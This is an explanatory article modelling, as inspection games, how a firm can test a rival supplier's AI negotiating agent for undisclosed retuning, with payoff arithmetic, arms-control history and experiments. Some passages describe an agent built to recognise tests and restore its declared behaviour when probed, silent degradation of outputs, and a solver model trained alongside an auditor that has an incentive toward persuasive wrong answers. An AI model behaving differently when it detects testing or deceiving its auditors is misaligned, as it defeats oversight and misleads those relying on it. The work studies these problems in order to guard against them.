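# Inspection-game models of testing a rival's AI agent for undisclosed changes

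## Quiet changes to a rival's AI agent and the idea of an inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties. One has agreed to follow a rule but may gain by breaking it, and the other can check for violations, but not everywhere or all the time. Game theorists built the first such models in the early 1960s for arms control treaties. The same reasoning applies when a firm or state deals with a rival through an AI agent the rival owns, because the owner can change the agent without telling anyone and the other side has to test it to find out.

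Suppose a manufacturer buys components every week from a supplier that negotiates through an AI agent running on a large language model. Before the manufacturer signed the contract, the supplier declared that the agent would concede at a stated pace and would not charge more for urgent orders. The manufacturer relied on this, so it stopped collecting competing quotes and began telling the agent its real deadlines.

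In this example the supplier is the *principal*, the party that owns and configures an AI agent and gains from what it does. The agent is the *delegate*. The manufacturer is the *counterparty*, or the *tester* when it pays for a test of the delegate. *Quiet retuning* means any undisclosed change to the delegate's weights, instructions or settings that alters how it behaves.

Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Liang and Xu also ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in which the buyer knew the state of demand and the seller did not. Each agent's patience was set in its prompt as a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after one more round of talks. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's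 design produced in how the agents divided the surplus.

The owner can change such a setting by editing a line of text, and the honest value is not always the most profitable. When delay cost the firms little, buyers did better on average with five of the nine models if the prompt understated their patience. However, both agents knew both settings, and Liang and Xu did not test what happens when one side hides its own. Their experiment shows that the setting strongly affects results, but how much a secret change would earn is still unknown.

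### Why an owner would keep the change secret

The supplier can profit from secretly making its agent charge more for urgent orders because the manufacturer still trusts the declared policy and keeps revealing its deadlines. If the supplier announced the change, the manufacturer would stop revealing them and go back to collecting quotes, and most of the extra profit would disappear. The secret change is therefore most profitable once the manufacturer has fully adapted to the declared policy.

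A careful manufacturer can foresee this before it signs, so it has little reason to rely on a declaration it cannot check. Honest suppliers then lose business along with dishonest ones, which gives them their own reason to want the manufacturer to be able to test. Economists studied commitments that outsiders cannot see long before AI agents. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that under standard assumptions a contract with an agent cannot commit the principal if outsiders cannot see the contract. Terms written for other reasons, such as sharing risk, can still bind the agent as a side effect. Bagwell (1995) showed in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a commitment outsiders can see may lose its advantage if they observe it with slight noise.

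### What an owner can change

A deployed agent includes more than a trained model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers. The right-hand column of the table below applies these layers to the supplier's agent.

| Layer | What can change | What the supplier might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) | Train the agent further on past deals in which the seller held out |
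| System | System prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing between models, computing budget per answer | Add an instruction to raise prices for urgent orders, or connect a database of the manufacturer's past deadlines |
| Surface | Differences between a chatbot and the programming interface (API), or a swap of models in mid-session | Bring in a tougher model after the opening offer |

Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a routing rule or a safety classifier as a silent update even when the weights stay the same. This matters to the manufacturer because proof that the supplier still runs the same model would not show whether the instructions given to that model had changed. Outsiders lack even that proof, since none of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes information that would let an outsider verify that the system it serves is the one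 its safety documents describe.

Even the supplier may not know of every change. If it rents its model, the provider may replace the model without changing its name. The identifier "deepseek-chat", for example, was used for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Most undisclosed changes have no hostile purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers alter their models, often without notice, to improve safety, cut costs or move to different infrastructure. The paper also lists accidents. In 2025, rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone found the bugs, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Changes of all kinds are frequent.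 *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in about four months of monitoring 189 services.

Other changes are deliberate and hidden. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it stated in the system card that it would use a classifier to watch for users developing frontier language models and silently degrade the model's answers to them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts the episode and reports that, after a public outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback to an older model. The company had disclosed the original practice in general, but a user would not have known when it applied.

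For the two trading firms, retuning is harmful when it breaks the declared policy and shifts value from the manufacturer to the supplier. A cost-saving update that leaves the bargaining terms alone is not harmful, even if nobody announced it. A statistical test can detect a change in outputs but not the motive behind it. An accident at the model provider and a deliberate edit by the supplier can produce the same test result.

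### Players, moves and payoffs

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector, whose resources allow only partial checks, verifies that an inspectee keeps to certain rules. A full description of such a game names the players, their possible moves and the payoff each receives from every combination of moves. Here the players are the manufacturer and the supplier. Each week the supplier either retunes the agent or leaves it alone, and the manufacturer either tests it or does not.

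Three numbers fix the supplier's payoffs. They are invented, and small enough to keep the arithmetic easy.

- The *gain*, G, is what the principal earns in a period from a change that the tester does not detect. Here G = 20 a week, say in thousands of dollars.
- The *penalty*, B, is what the principal loses when the tester detects a change, through damages, lost orders or a worse contract. Here B = 80, so a supplier whose change comes to light ends up 80 worse off than if it had left the agent alone.
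- The *power*, w, is the probability that one test detects a change that the principal has made. Here w = 0.5, so a single test misses half of all changes.

If the supplier retunes and the manufacturer tests, the supplier has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 80, for an average loss of 30.

| Payoff to the supplier | Leaves the agent alone | Retunes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer tests | 0 | −30 on average |
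| Manufacturer does not test | 0 | +20 |

The manufacturer does best when the supplier leaves the agent alone and no test is needed, and worst when the supplier retunes the agent without being detected. Avenhaus assumes that an inspector would rather see no violation than catch one. The same holds here, because the manufacturer wants the prices it agreed to, and a successful accusation is second best.

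No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the manufacturer tests every week, the supplier leaves the agent alone. The manufacturer then finds nothing and would like to save the cost of testing, but once it stops, the supplier can again gain by retuning the agent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a game like this one, the equilibrium consists of *mixed strategies*, in which each player chooses among its moves at random with set probabilities. The manufacturer's probability of testing in a given week is the *test frequency*, p.

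Avenhaus illustrates the idea with ticket checks on public transport. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the probability of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, the operator reaches that point by checking one passenger in twenty. Dodging becomes profitable if the operator checks fewer passengers than that, while checking more costs the operator money without changing what a passenger who decides by expected cost will do.

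Testing an AI agent, unlike most ticket checks, requires a statistical judgement. Chauvin and colleagues treat change detection as a choice between the hypotheses that the model is the same as before and that it has changed. The test can miss a real change, with probability 1 − w. It can also report a change when nobody made one, and the probability of this is the *false alarm rate*. A tester can usually raise the power of a test by accepting weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. In the trading case, a false alarm leads the manufacturer to accuse a partner that has kept its word.

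The last basic quantity is the *detection delay*, the time between a change and its discovery. If the supplier retunes at the start of week 3 and the manufacturer finds out at the start of week 8, the supplier has collected five weeks of gain, a total of 100, which already exceeds the penalty of 80.

### From test bans to audits

The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of such games in the early 1960s. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) gave the inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events. These could be goods from an assembly line or seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory did not fit because the violator could tamper with the population the inspector sampled.

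The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection. The violator breaks the rule at most once, can see whether the inspector has come, and gains 1 if it escapes or loses 1 if it is caught. An inspector who always inspects in the same period leaves the other one free for a violation. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. A violator who acts in the first period then escapes two times in three and expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, one time in three the inspection has already been used and it can then break the rule safely, so it again expects 1/3.

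Dresher's inspector does not need to know whether a violation has already gone undetected, because the best inspection plan is the same either way. The plan also stays the same when the violator may act several times for different rewards, as von Stengel showed in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). A manufacturer that cannot tell whether the supplier has already altered the agent is in a similar position.

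In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other side's gain, and let the inspector announce a randomised plan in advance. The other party had promised to keep the rule, so it could hardly announce a plan to break it. Later writers recast the Dresher and Maschler game as one between a customs officer and a smuggler. Ferguson and Melolidakis use this version in *On the Inspection Game*.

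*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes three periods of work. Maschler wrote in the first, from about 1961 to 1968, when the subject was a nuclear test ban and measurement error received little attention. The second began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspectors under the treaty had to judge whether nuclear material was missing from accounts that were never exact, so modelers added the statistics of missed violations and false alarms. The third period, after 1985, included treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, as well as the failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

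The mathematics spread to auditing, insurance and pollution control, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey in *Inspection games*. Their general model is a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. Researchers have also begun to apply inspection games to AI oversight. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), for example, sets up a game between a "solver" and an "auditor". However, the classical results on deterrence concern states, taxpayers and passengers, and they apply to the supplier and its agent only to the extent that the same assumptions hold.

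### Where AI agents strain the older models

Changes to an agent are easy to make and undo. In Dresher's game, an inspection catches only a violation that happens in the same period. In the later safeguards models that Avenhaus describes, it can also catch an earlier one. A retuned agent can fit either model, because the supplier may leave a new instruction in place for months, or insert it for one negotiation and delete it the same evening. Forethought adds that such changes can target a small group of users or a single person. The supplier could keep the declared policy for every customer except the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would learn nothing by comparing experiences with the others.

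Many tests cost almost nothing, whereas the older models assume that inspections are scarce. One audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges in *API-TAIL* (2026), and the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* costs about $0.14 a year to run. These prices are for testers who can send any prompt to a public service. Access may limit the manufacturer's testing more than money does, because it may meet the supplier's agent only in the weekly negotiation, and six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it.

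Cheap tests can also be weak. According to *API-TAIL*, honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way. A test therefore has to tolerate harmless variation, and a small deliberate change can go undetected within that tolerance. The running example allows for this by assuming a test power of 0.5.

The agent may also recognise a test, just as habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before a check began. Avenhaus gives this as one reason why the inspectors brought in less than its model predicts. The model predicts that they should break even, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost. An AI agent could recognise tests automatically. The classifier in the Claude Fable case was meant to pick out one kind of request and trigger different behaviour, and a supplier could use the same technique to restore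 the declared policy whenever incoming messages look like a test. The manufacturer's test would then have far less power than the 0.5 the manufacturer measured on an agent without such a classifier.

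## When testing deters: gain, penalty and the chance of detection

A supplier that considers retuning its agent for a single week weighs a gain of 20 against a penalty of 80. The manufacturer discovers the change only if it tests that week (probability p) and the test detects it (power w), so the chance of discovery is p × w. On average the supplier therefore earns

(1 − pw) × G − pw × B, which equals G − pw × (G + B).

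Quiet retuning loses money once the overall chance of detection, pw, exceeds G/(G + B), the *deterrence threshold*. In the example, the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. The manufacturer's test has a power of 0.5, so the manufacturer reaches the threshold by testing in 40% of weeks. If the test had a power of 0.8, the manufacturer would need to test in only 25% of weeks.

A test with a power below 0.2 cannot deter this supplier, however often the manufacturer uses it. If the power is 0.1 and the manufacturer tests every week, the supplier still earns 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 a week by retuning. The manufacturer would need a more powerful test or a larger penalty.

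The minimum chance of detection needed to deter undisclosed changes depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain. It is 50% when the penalty equals the gain and 5% when the penalty is nineteen times the gain.

Avenhaus derived the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. His version uses the non-detection probability β, the chance that the inspector misses a violation. The state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, so it complies if β is below 1/(1 + d/b). With d = 20 and b = 80 the limit is 0.8, so the chance of detection must again exceed 20%. Avenhaus applies β to an inspection that takes place, but the supplier's chance of escaping detection also depends on how often nobody tests in a given week.

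Some arms control officials have objected to this kind of calculation because it assumes that a state might break a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that compliance is the state's best choice is to work out what it would get from a violation. The manufacturer can likewise make this calculation without suspecting its supplier of anything.

False alarms raise the amount of testing needed because the supplier sometimes incurs the penalty even when it has kept its word, so it has less to lose by retuning. Suppose the manufacturer imposes the full penalty of 80 whenever a test reports a change. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it must test in about 43% of weeks, up from 40% with no false alarms. At a rate of 25%, this rises to 67%.

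### When both sides choose at once

So far we have treated the manufacturer's test frequency as fixed, but the manufacturer chooses it, and testing costs money. Suppose one test costs the manufacturer 1. An undetected change costs it 60, because the manufacturer pays more for urgent orders and keeps revealing its deadlines. A detected change costs it 10, because it can correct the price and protect itself. These figures, like the supplier's, are invented.

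If the supplier retunes and the manufacturer tests, the manufacturer is equally likely to lose 10 or 60. Including the cost of the test, its average loss is 36.

| Payoff to manufacturer, supplier | Supplier leaves the agent alone | Supplier retunes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer tests | −1, 0 | −36, −30 |
| Manufacturer does not test | 0, 0 | −60, +20 |

Neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. In the mixed equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either move. The supplier is indifferent when the manufacturer tests in 40% of weeks, since 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 20 = 0.

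Detecting a change reduces the manufacturer's loss from 60 to 10, a saving of 50. A test detects half of all changes, so testing in a week when the agent has been retuned saves 25 on average. If the supplier retunes in a fraction r of weeks, a test saves 25r on average and costs 1, so the manufacturer breaks even at r = 1/25, or 4%.

In equilibrium, the manufacturer tests in 40% of weeks and the supplier retunes in 4%, about two weeks a year. One test in fifty detects a change, but because the manufacturer does not test every week, it catches the supplier about once in 125 weeks. It loses an average of 2.4 a week, 0.4 from testing and 2 from retuning.

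Two formulas summarise the result:

- test frequency = G / (w × (G + B))
- retuning rate = cost of a test / (w × what detection saves the tester)

Both include the power of the test. The only other terms are the supplier's payoffs in the first and the manufacturer's in the second. The table below changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Test frequency | Retuning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 4% |
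| Penalty doubles to 160 | 22% | 4% |
| Gain doubles to 40 | 67% | 4% |
| Cost of a test halves to 0.5 | 40% | 2% |
| Power rises to 0.8 | 25% | 2.5% |

A more powerful test lowers both the testing rate and the retuning rate, while a cheaper one lowers only the retuning rate. If the manufacturer could test for 16 cents, roughly the price of the API audits described earlier, the supplier would retune in about one week in 150,000, but the manufacturer would still have to test in 40% of weeks. Each test may cost the manufacturer much more than the API charge, however, if it uses up a real negotiation or annoys a supplier the manufacturer needs.

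### The paradox of penalties

When the penalty doubles, the supplier retunes exactly as often as before, because the manufacturer responds by testing less, which cancels the extra deterrence. The manufacturer spends about 0.18 a week less on tests but loses the same amount to changes it no longer catches, so its average loss stays at 2.4.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about crime. When a game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, changing one player's payoffs alters the other player's behaviour. A larger penalty therefore changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. Tsebelis contrasts a person without an umbrella guessing whether it will rain with a driver in a hurry guessing whether the police are patrolling. The police respond to how people drive, but the weather does not respond to anyone's plans. He calls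 it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat the police like the weather, and he finds this mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

This criticism is aimed at the economic model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. In Becker's model, an offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a larger penalty always makes crime less attractive. The one-week calculation at the start of this section has the same form. It correctly shows what the supplier should do at a given test frequency, but it cannot determine what frequency the manufacturer will choose.

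Even within the model, the paradox applies only when testing every week would deter the supplier. If the penalty were 15, the threshold would be 57%, which a test with a power of 0.5 cannot reach, and the supplier would retune every week. Raising the penalty to 25 would lower the threshold to 44% and the retuning rate from 100% to 4%. Raising the penalty further would only reduce testing.

The result also depends on whether the manufacturer receives the penalty. The calculation assumes that it does not, as when the supplier pays a fine to a regulator or loses other customers. If the extra 80 instead goes to the manufacturer as damages, a detected change leaves the manufacturer 70 better off instead of 10 worse off. The manufacturer then has a stronger reason to test, and the supplier can retune in only 1.5% of weeks before testing becomes worthwhile. A clause that pays damages to the tester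 therefore avoids the paradox, though where penalties between rivals come from is a separate problem.

Payments in the other direction can do harm. If the manufacturer had to pay the supplier 1 for every test that found nothing, each test would cost the manufacturer about twice as much, and the retuning rate would rise to about 8%. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) describe similar predictions in *Encouraging Compliance*. The standard analysis of their inspection game predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses for compliance encourage violations. Fines did deter violations in their experiment.

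Another objection, which William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook raised in a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis, is that two sides who meet repeatedly could agree that one obeys the rule and the other stops inspecting. Such a deal can be stable if they meet often enough, and larger penalties make it easier to sustain, so penalties would reduce crime after all. Tsebelis replied that such agreements are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and inhabitants, and Rauhut and Junker (2009) agree with him in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

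Two firms that trade every week are much closer to the small town than to the city. But the deal does not work with the payoffs in the table, because a supplier that leaves its agent alone gets 0 whether or not the manufacturer tests, so it would lose nothing if testing resumed. For the deal to work, the supplier must value being trusted, for example because a trusted supplier receives larger orders. The manufacturer must also be able to notice a breach after it has stopped testing, for example through a rise in its costs.

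Finally, the paradox assumes that the manufacturer decides afresh each week and cannot commit to a testing rate in advance. If it could commit to testing in slightly more than 40% of weeks, it would deter the supplier completely, at a cost of slightly more than 0.4 a week instead of 2.4.

### Laboratory inspection games

Experiments can test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. Field studies of punishment have produced conflicting results, and they cannot easily separate the effect of a penalty from that of the enforcement that accompanies it. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) introduced a laboratory design to test the prediction.

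Rauhut and Junker report two experiments on the same question, with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then assigned half of them to be inspectors and half to be potential thieves for 30 rounds. In each round it formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each inspector watched one of them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points on a check, which always detected a theft if there was one, and received 10 points if it did.

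The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high fine, so the order could not explain the result. A thief who was caught kept the gain of 5 but paid the fine, which left a net penalty of 1 or 20. The deterrence thresholds were therefore 5/6 (83%) and 5/25 (20%). Since the inspectors' payoffs never changed, the theft rate should have been 50% under both fines.

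The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds, with the first experiment before the second.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection rate, observed | 48–56%, 54–64% | 31–40%, 42–56% |
| Theft rate, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft rate, observed | 54–66%, 64–72% | 33–46%, 44–52% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but they adjusted much less than the equilibrium requires. Theft also fell, which is another departure from the equilibrium, and the fine affected theft more than it affected inspection. The fall in theft is consistent with the small change in inspection. With an inspection rate of about 50% under the low fine, a theft earned 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points on average. With a rate of about 40% under the high fine, it lost an average of 5 points.

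Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment with artificial players who learned from experience. When the players always chose the better option based on what they had seen, their average behaviour matched the equilibrium, although theft and inspection rates swung widely. Adding random errors to the players' estimates of each other's behaviour did not reproduce the human results, but adding random influences to the whole decision did, at a weight of about 50%. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people reason imperfectly about their opponents.

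This finding weakens the paradox for human decision-makers, but it may not carry over fully to two firms. The participants met new partners every round and played for small sums. A firm that negotiates with the same supplier every week can study its opponent, and software could calculate an equilibrium test frequency without being slow to adjust, as the inspectors were. The better the two sides calculate, the closer they should come to the result in which a larger penalty does not increase honesty.

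In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) examined what offenders infer from a penalty when they cannot see how intensively anyone is checking. They divided 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection from five levels between 25% and 85%, and higher levels cost more. The first member saw the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability. In two versions of the game a participant chose the penalty, and in a third the computer drew it at random.

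When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers combined higher penalties with more detection, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But these enforcers were not paid for catching anyone, so one who cared only about money would always have picked the cheapest detection level. Their choices therefore reflect a wish to protect the donation or to punish. Enforcers may have motives missing from the payoff table, but the result does not test the equilibrium for a manufacturer that checks its supplier to save money.

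The possible takers did not see the connection between penalty and detection. Their average estimate of the detection probability was almost the same at every penalty, although about a third expected more detection at higher penalties and another third expected less. Higher penalties still reduced taking, as the one-week calculation predicts when beliefs about detection don't change. The deterrence threshold was 94% with a penalty of 100, which was above the highest detection level available, and 44% with a penalty of 1,900.

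If suppliers think the same way, a large penalty in the contract will discourage retuning only because of its size, and suppliers will learn little from it about how often the manufacturer tests.

### A solver and an auditor trained together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes the same equilibrium in language model training. A solver model answers a question, and an auditor model decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver has some incentive to give a persuasive but wrong answer, because ordinary training can reward plausible guesses. "Incentive" here means that training makes a behaviour more likely, and the paper does not assume the model thinks about rewards.

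The solver's payoffs determine the equilibrium audit rate, which equals the extra reward for misbehaving divided by the difference between the reward for a good answer and the punishment for a bad one that the auditor catches. This is the deterrence threshold in different notation. Stronger punishment of the solver therefore leads to less auditing, just as a larger penalty leads the manufacturer to test less. The auditor's reward for a catch, cost of an audit and cost of a false alarm determine how often the solver behaves well.

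The paper adds that models in training do not jump to an equilibrium and in general do not settle at one. As the solver improves, auditing becomes less worthwhile, so the auditor does less of it and the solver can misbehave again. To counter this, the paper proposes adjusting the rewards throughout training. After each stage, a controller measures how well the pair is doing and selects one of eight reward tables for the next stage.

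The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor could then write a test meant to make a faulty program fail. Over 80 stages with adjusted rewards, the share of problems for which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, that share ended at about 60%.

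On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the wrong-answer rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a pair trained with a simple fixed reward. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining many more tasks than the fixed-reward version did. It also solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

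The algebra applies to the manufacturer and its supplier, but the training result mostly does not. A developer who trains both models can change either side's rewards whenever auditing slackens, but the manufacturer cannot rewrite the supplier's payoffs each week. The supplier is also a firm that chooses its agent's settings, not a model under training. Finally, the experiment changed whole reward tables at once, so it does not show the effect of a larger penalty alone.

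### Ticket checks in Munich

In the ticket-check model described earlier, the probability of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. The model also predicts that the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of one check divided by the fine, which leaves the operator indifferent about checking. Avenhaus compared the model with figures from Munich.

The paradox of penalties does not apply to this model because the operator keeps the fines. If a check costs 1.50 euros and the fine is 60 euros, 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves both the number of checks and the dodging rate, which falls to 1.25%.

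Munich's figures roughly matched the first prediction but not the second, which was that fines should exactly cover the cost of checks, regardless of the fare or the number of passengers checked. Fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost.

The shortfall could be due to fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors in time, or to passengers who were more honest than in the model. The manufacturer would face the same ambiguity. In equilibrium one test in fifty should detect a change. If only one in a hundred does, the supplier may be retuning half as often as predicted, or its agent may be recognising half of the tests.

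Honest mistakes explain little of the gap. Avenhaus found that including passengers who own a monthly ticket but leave it at home did not change the results significantly.

He gives as a further reason that the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel. Research on arms control suggests dividing the inspected activity into groups and checking most heavily the groups where a violation is most profitable, which is also where violations concentrate.

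The supplier's gain is just as uneven, because changing its urgent-order pricing earns most when an order is urgent. Suppose one week in four brings an urgent order, and retuning earns 50 in those weeks and 10 in the others. The average gain is still 20, but testing in a random 40% of weeks no longer deters retuning, because the supplier earns 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 80 = 24 on average by retuning in an urgent week. To remove the profit, the manufacturer must test in 77% of urgent weeks and 22% of the others. That is about 36% of all weeks, compared with 40% under random testing.

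## Announcing a testing policy and keeping to it

In the games so far, the manufacturer decides each week whether to test. Suppose instead that it announces a testing rate before the supplier configures its agent, and must keep to it. The supplier then chooses its best response. Committing to a testing policy first in this way is called *inspector leadership*. Economists call games with this order of moves Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can raise its profit by fixing its output before a competitor does.

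The manufacturer commits to a probability of testing in each week, not to a list of weeks. In the version von Stengel analyses, a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable odds determines in each period whether the inspector inspects. The supplier knows the odds when it sets up its agent, but not whether the manufacturer will test that week.

### What the announcement is worth

The payoffs are the same as in the previous section. The supplier gains 20 by retuning in a week without a test and loses 30 on average by retuning in a week with one. A test costs the manufacturer 1. A retuned agent costs it 60 in an untested week and 36, including the test, in a tested one.

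| Announced test rate | Supplier's average from retuning | Supplier's response | Manufacturer's average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | Retunes | 60 |
| 20% | +10 | Retunes | 55.2 |
| 39% | +0.5 | Retunes | 50.6 |
| 41% | −0.5 | Leaves the agent alone | 0.41 |
| 60% | −10 | Leaves the agent alone | 0.60 |
| 100% | −30 | Leaves the agent alone | 1.00 |

The manufacturer does best by announcing that it will test in just over 40% of weeks, which loses it about 0.4 a week. When both sides choose at once, it also tests in 40% of weeks but loses 2.4 a week, because the supplier retunes in 4% of weeks. A manufacturer that is free to stop testing has reason to continue only if the supplier sometimes retunes, whereas one that has committed to testing continues even if the supplier never does.

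The supplier averages 0 a week with or without the announcement. Von Stengel proves more generally that in a class of two-by-two inspection games, the leader announces the same probability that it would use in the mixed equilibrium, the follower's payoff stays the same, and the leader's rises. In the trading example, if a test costs c, commitment cuts the manufacturer's loss by five sixths, from 2.4c to 0.4c. This holds for any c below 25, the point at which testing stops being worthwhile.

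At exactly 40%, the supplier is indifferent between complying and retuning. Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would comply, and later authors gave a reason. If the supplier sometimes retuned at 40%, the manufacturer would announce 40.1% instead, which requires barely more testing and makes compliance strictly better for the supplier. So 40% can be the manufacturer's best announcement only if the supplier always complies at 40%.

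The manufacturer should leave a wider margin, because it does not know the supplier's gain exactly and testing too little costs far more than testing too much. If the true gain is 30 rather than 20, the necessary rate is about 55%. Announcing 55% instead of 41% costs an extra 0.15 a week, while announcing 41% when 55% is necessary costs about 50 a week.

Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. When the penalty doubles to 160, the manufacturer can deter the supplier by testing in 22% of weeks, and the manufacturer's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.22. Without commitment, its loss stays at 2.4 when the penalty doubles.

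### Announcing how much evidence is enough

False alarms give the manufacturer a second reason to skip tests. Suppose tests are free, but a false accusation lowers the manufacturer's payoff by 5 through bad feeling and wasted time. With a false alarm rate of 5%, testing an honest supplier lowers the payoff by 0.25 on average, so the manufacturer would rather not test a supplier it knows to be honest. Avenhaus shows that full compliance therefore cannot be an equilibrium in this game when the false alarm rate is fixed, even though his inspections are free. By his formula, the supplier would retune in about 1% of weeks.

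He then changes the rules so that the inspector inspects every time, chooses the false alarm rate, and announces it in a way the other side believes. The rate determines how much evidence is enough for an accusation. A lower rate requires stronger evidence, so the test misses more real changes.

Let F be what a false accusation costs the supplier and α the false alarm rate. An honest supplier loses Fα on average, while a supplier that retunes earns G − w(G + B). It complies when

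w ≥ (G + Fα) / (G + B).

With no false alarms, this is the deterrence threshold of 20%, and false alarms raise it. Avenhaus writes α₀ for the announced rate at which the two sides of the condition are equal.

The next table assumes that F = 20, that the test's scores follow a bell curve, and that the test has its usual power of 0.5 at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column leaves out the cost of running the test, as Avenhaus does.

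| Announced false alarm rate | Power | Supplier's average if it retunes | Supplier's average if it complies | Manufacturer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | +12.6 | −0.02 | 56.3 |
| 0.5% | 18% | +2.4 | −0.10 | 51.2 |
| 0.65% (α₀) | 20% | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 25% | −4.8 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 50% | −30 | −1.00 | 0.25 |

The manufacturer does best by announcing α₀ (0.65%), where it accuses an honest supplier about once in three years. Avenhaus finds it surprising that the inspected party complies at this rate, since it is indifferent between complying and violating. As with the 40% rate, the explanation is that if the supplier did not comply at 0.65%, the manufacturer would announce 0.7% instead.

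Whether it makes sense to test every week with such a strict standard depends on the price of a test. At 1 per test, the weekly policy costs 1.03, while testing in 41% of weeks with a false alarm rate of 5% costs 0.51 and also deters this supplier. At 16 cents per test, the strict weekly policy costs 0.03 and the looser one costs 0.10.

### The temptation to stop

If the supplier complies, then after a year of testing at 41% the manufacturer has paid for about 21 tests and found no changes, which looks to anyone reviewing the budget like a reason to stop testing. Skipping next week's test saves 1 and cannot affect a decision the supplier has already made. Von Stengel notes that an inspector who cannot commit would not inspect a party that acts legally. A supplier that expects the manufacturer to give in will not believe the announcement, and the two sides return to 40% testing and 4% retuning.

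Economists have modeled auditing both with and without the assumption that the auditor can commit to a policy. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered an investor who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended the idea to random audits in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*. In both of these models the auditor can commit to its policy, the other party reports honestly, and the auditor keeps paying for audits it knows will uncover no lie.

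Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected in *The Tax Compliance Game* that a tax agency decides which returns to audit after it has received them. In their model some taxpayers cheat in equilibrium, because if none did, the agency would have no reason to audit. Khalil (1997) similarly concluded in *Auditing Without Commitment*, which deals with contracts, that an employer that cannot promise to audit has to tolerate some false reports. In the trading example, the retuning rate is likewise zero with commitment and 4% without it.

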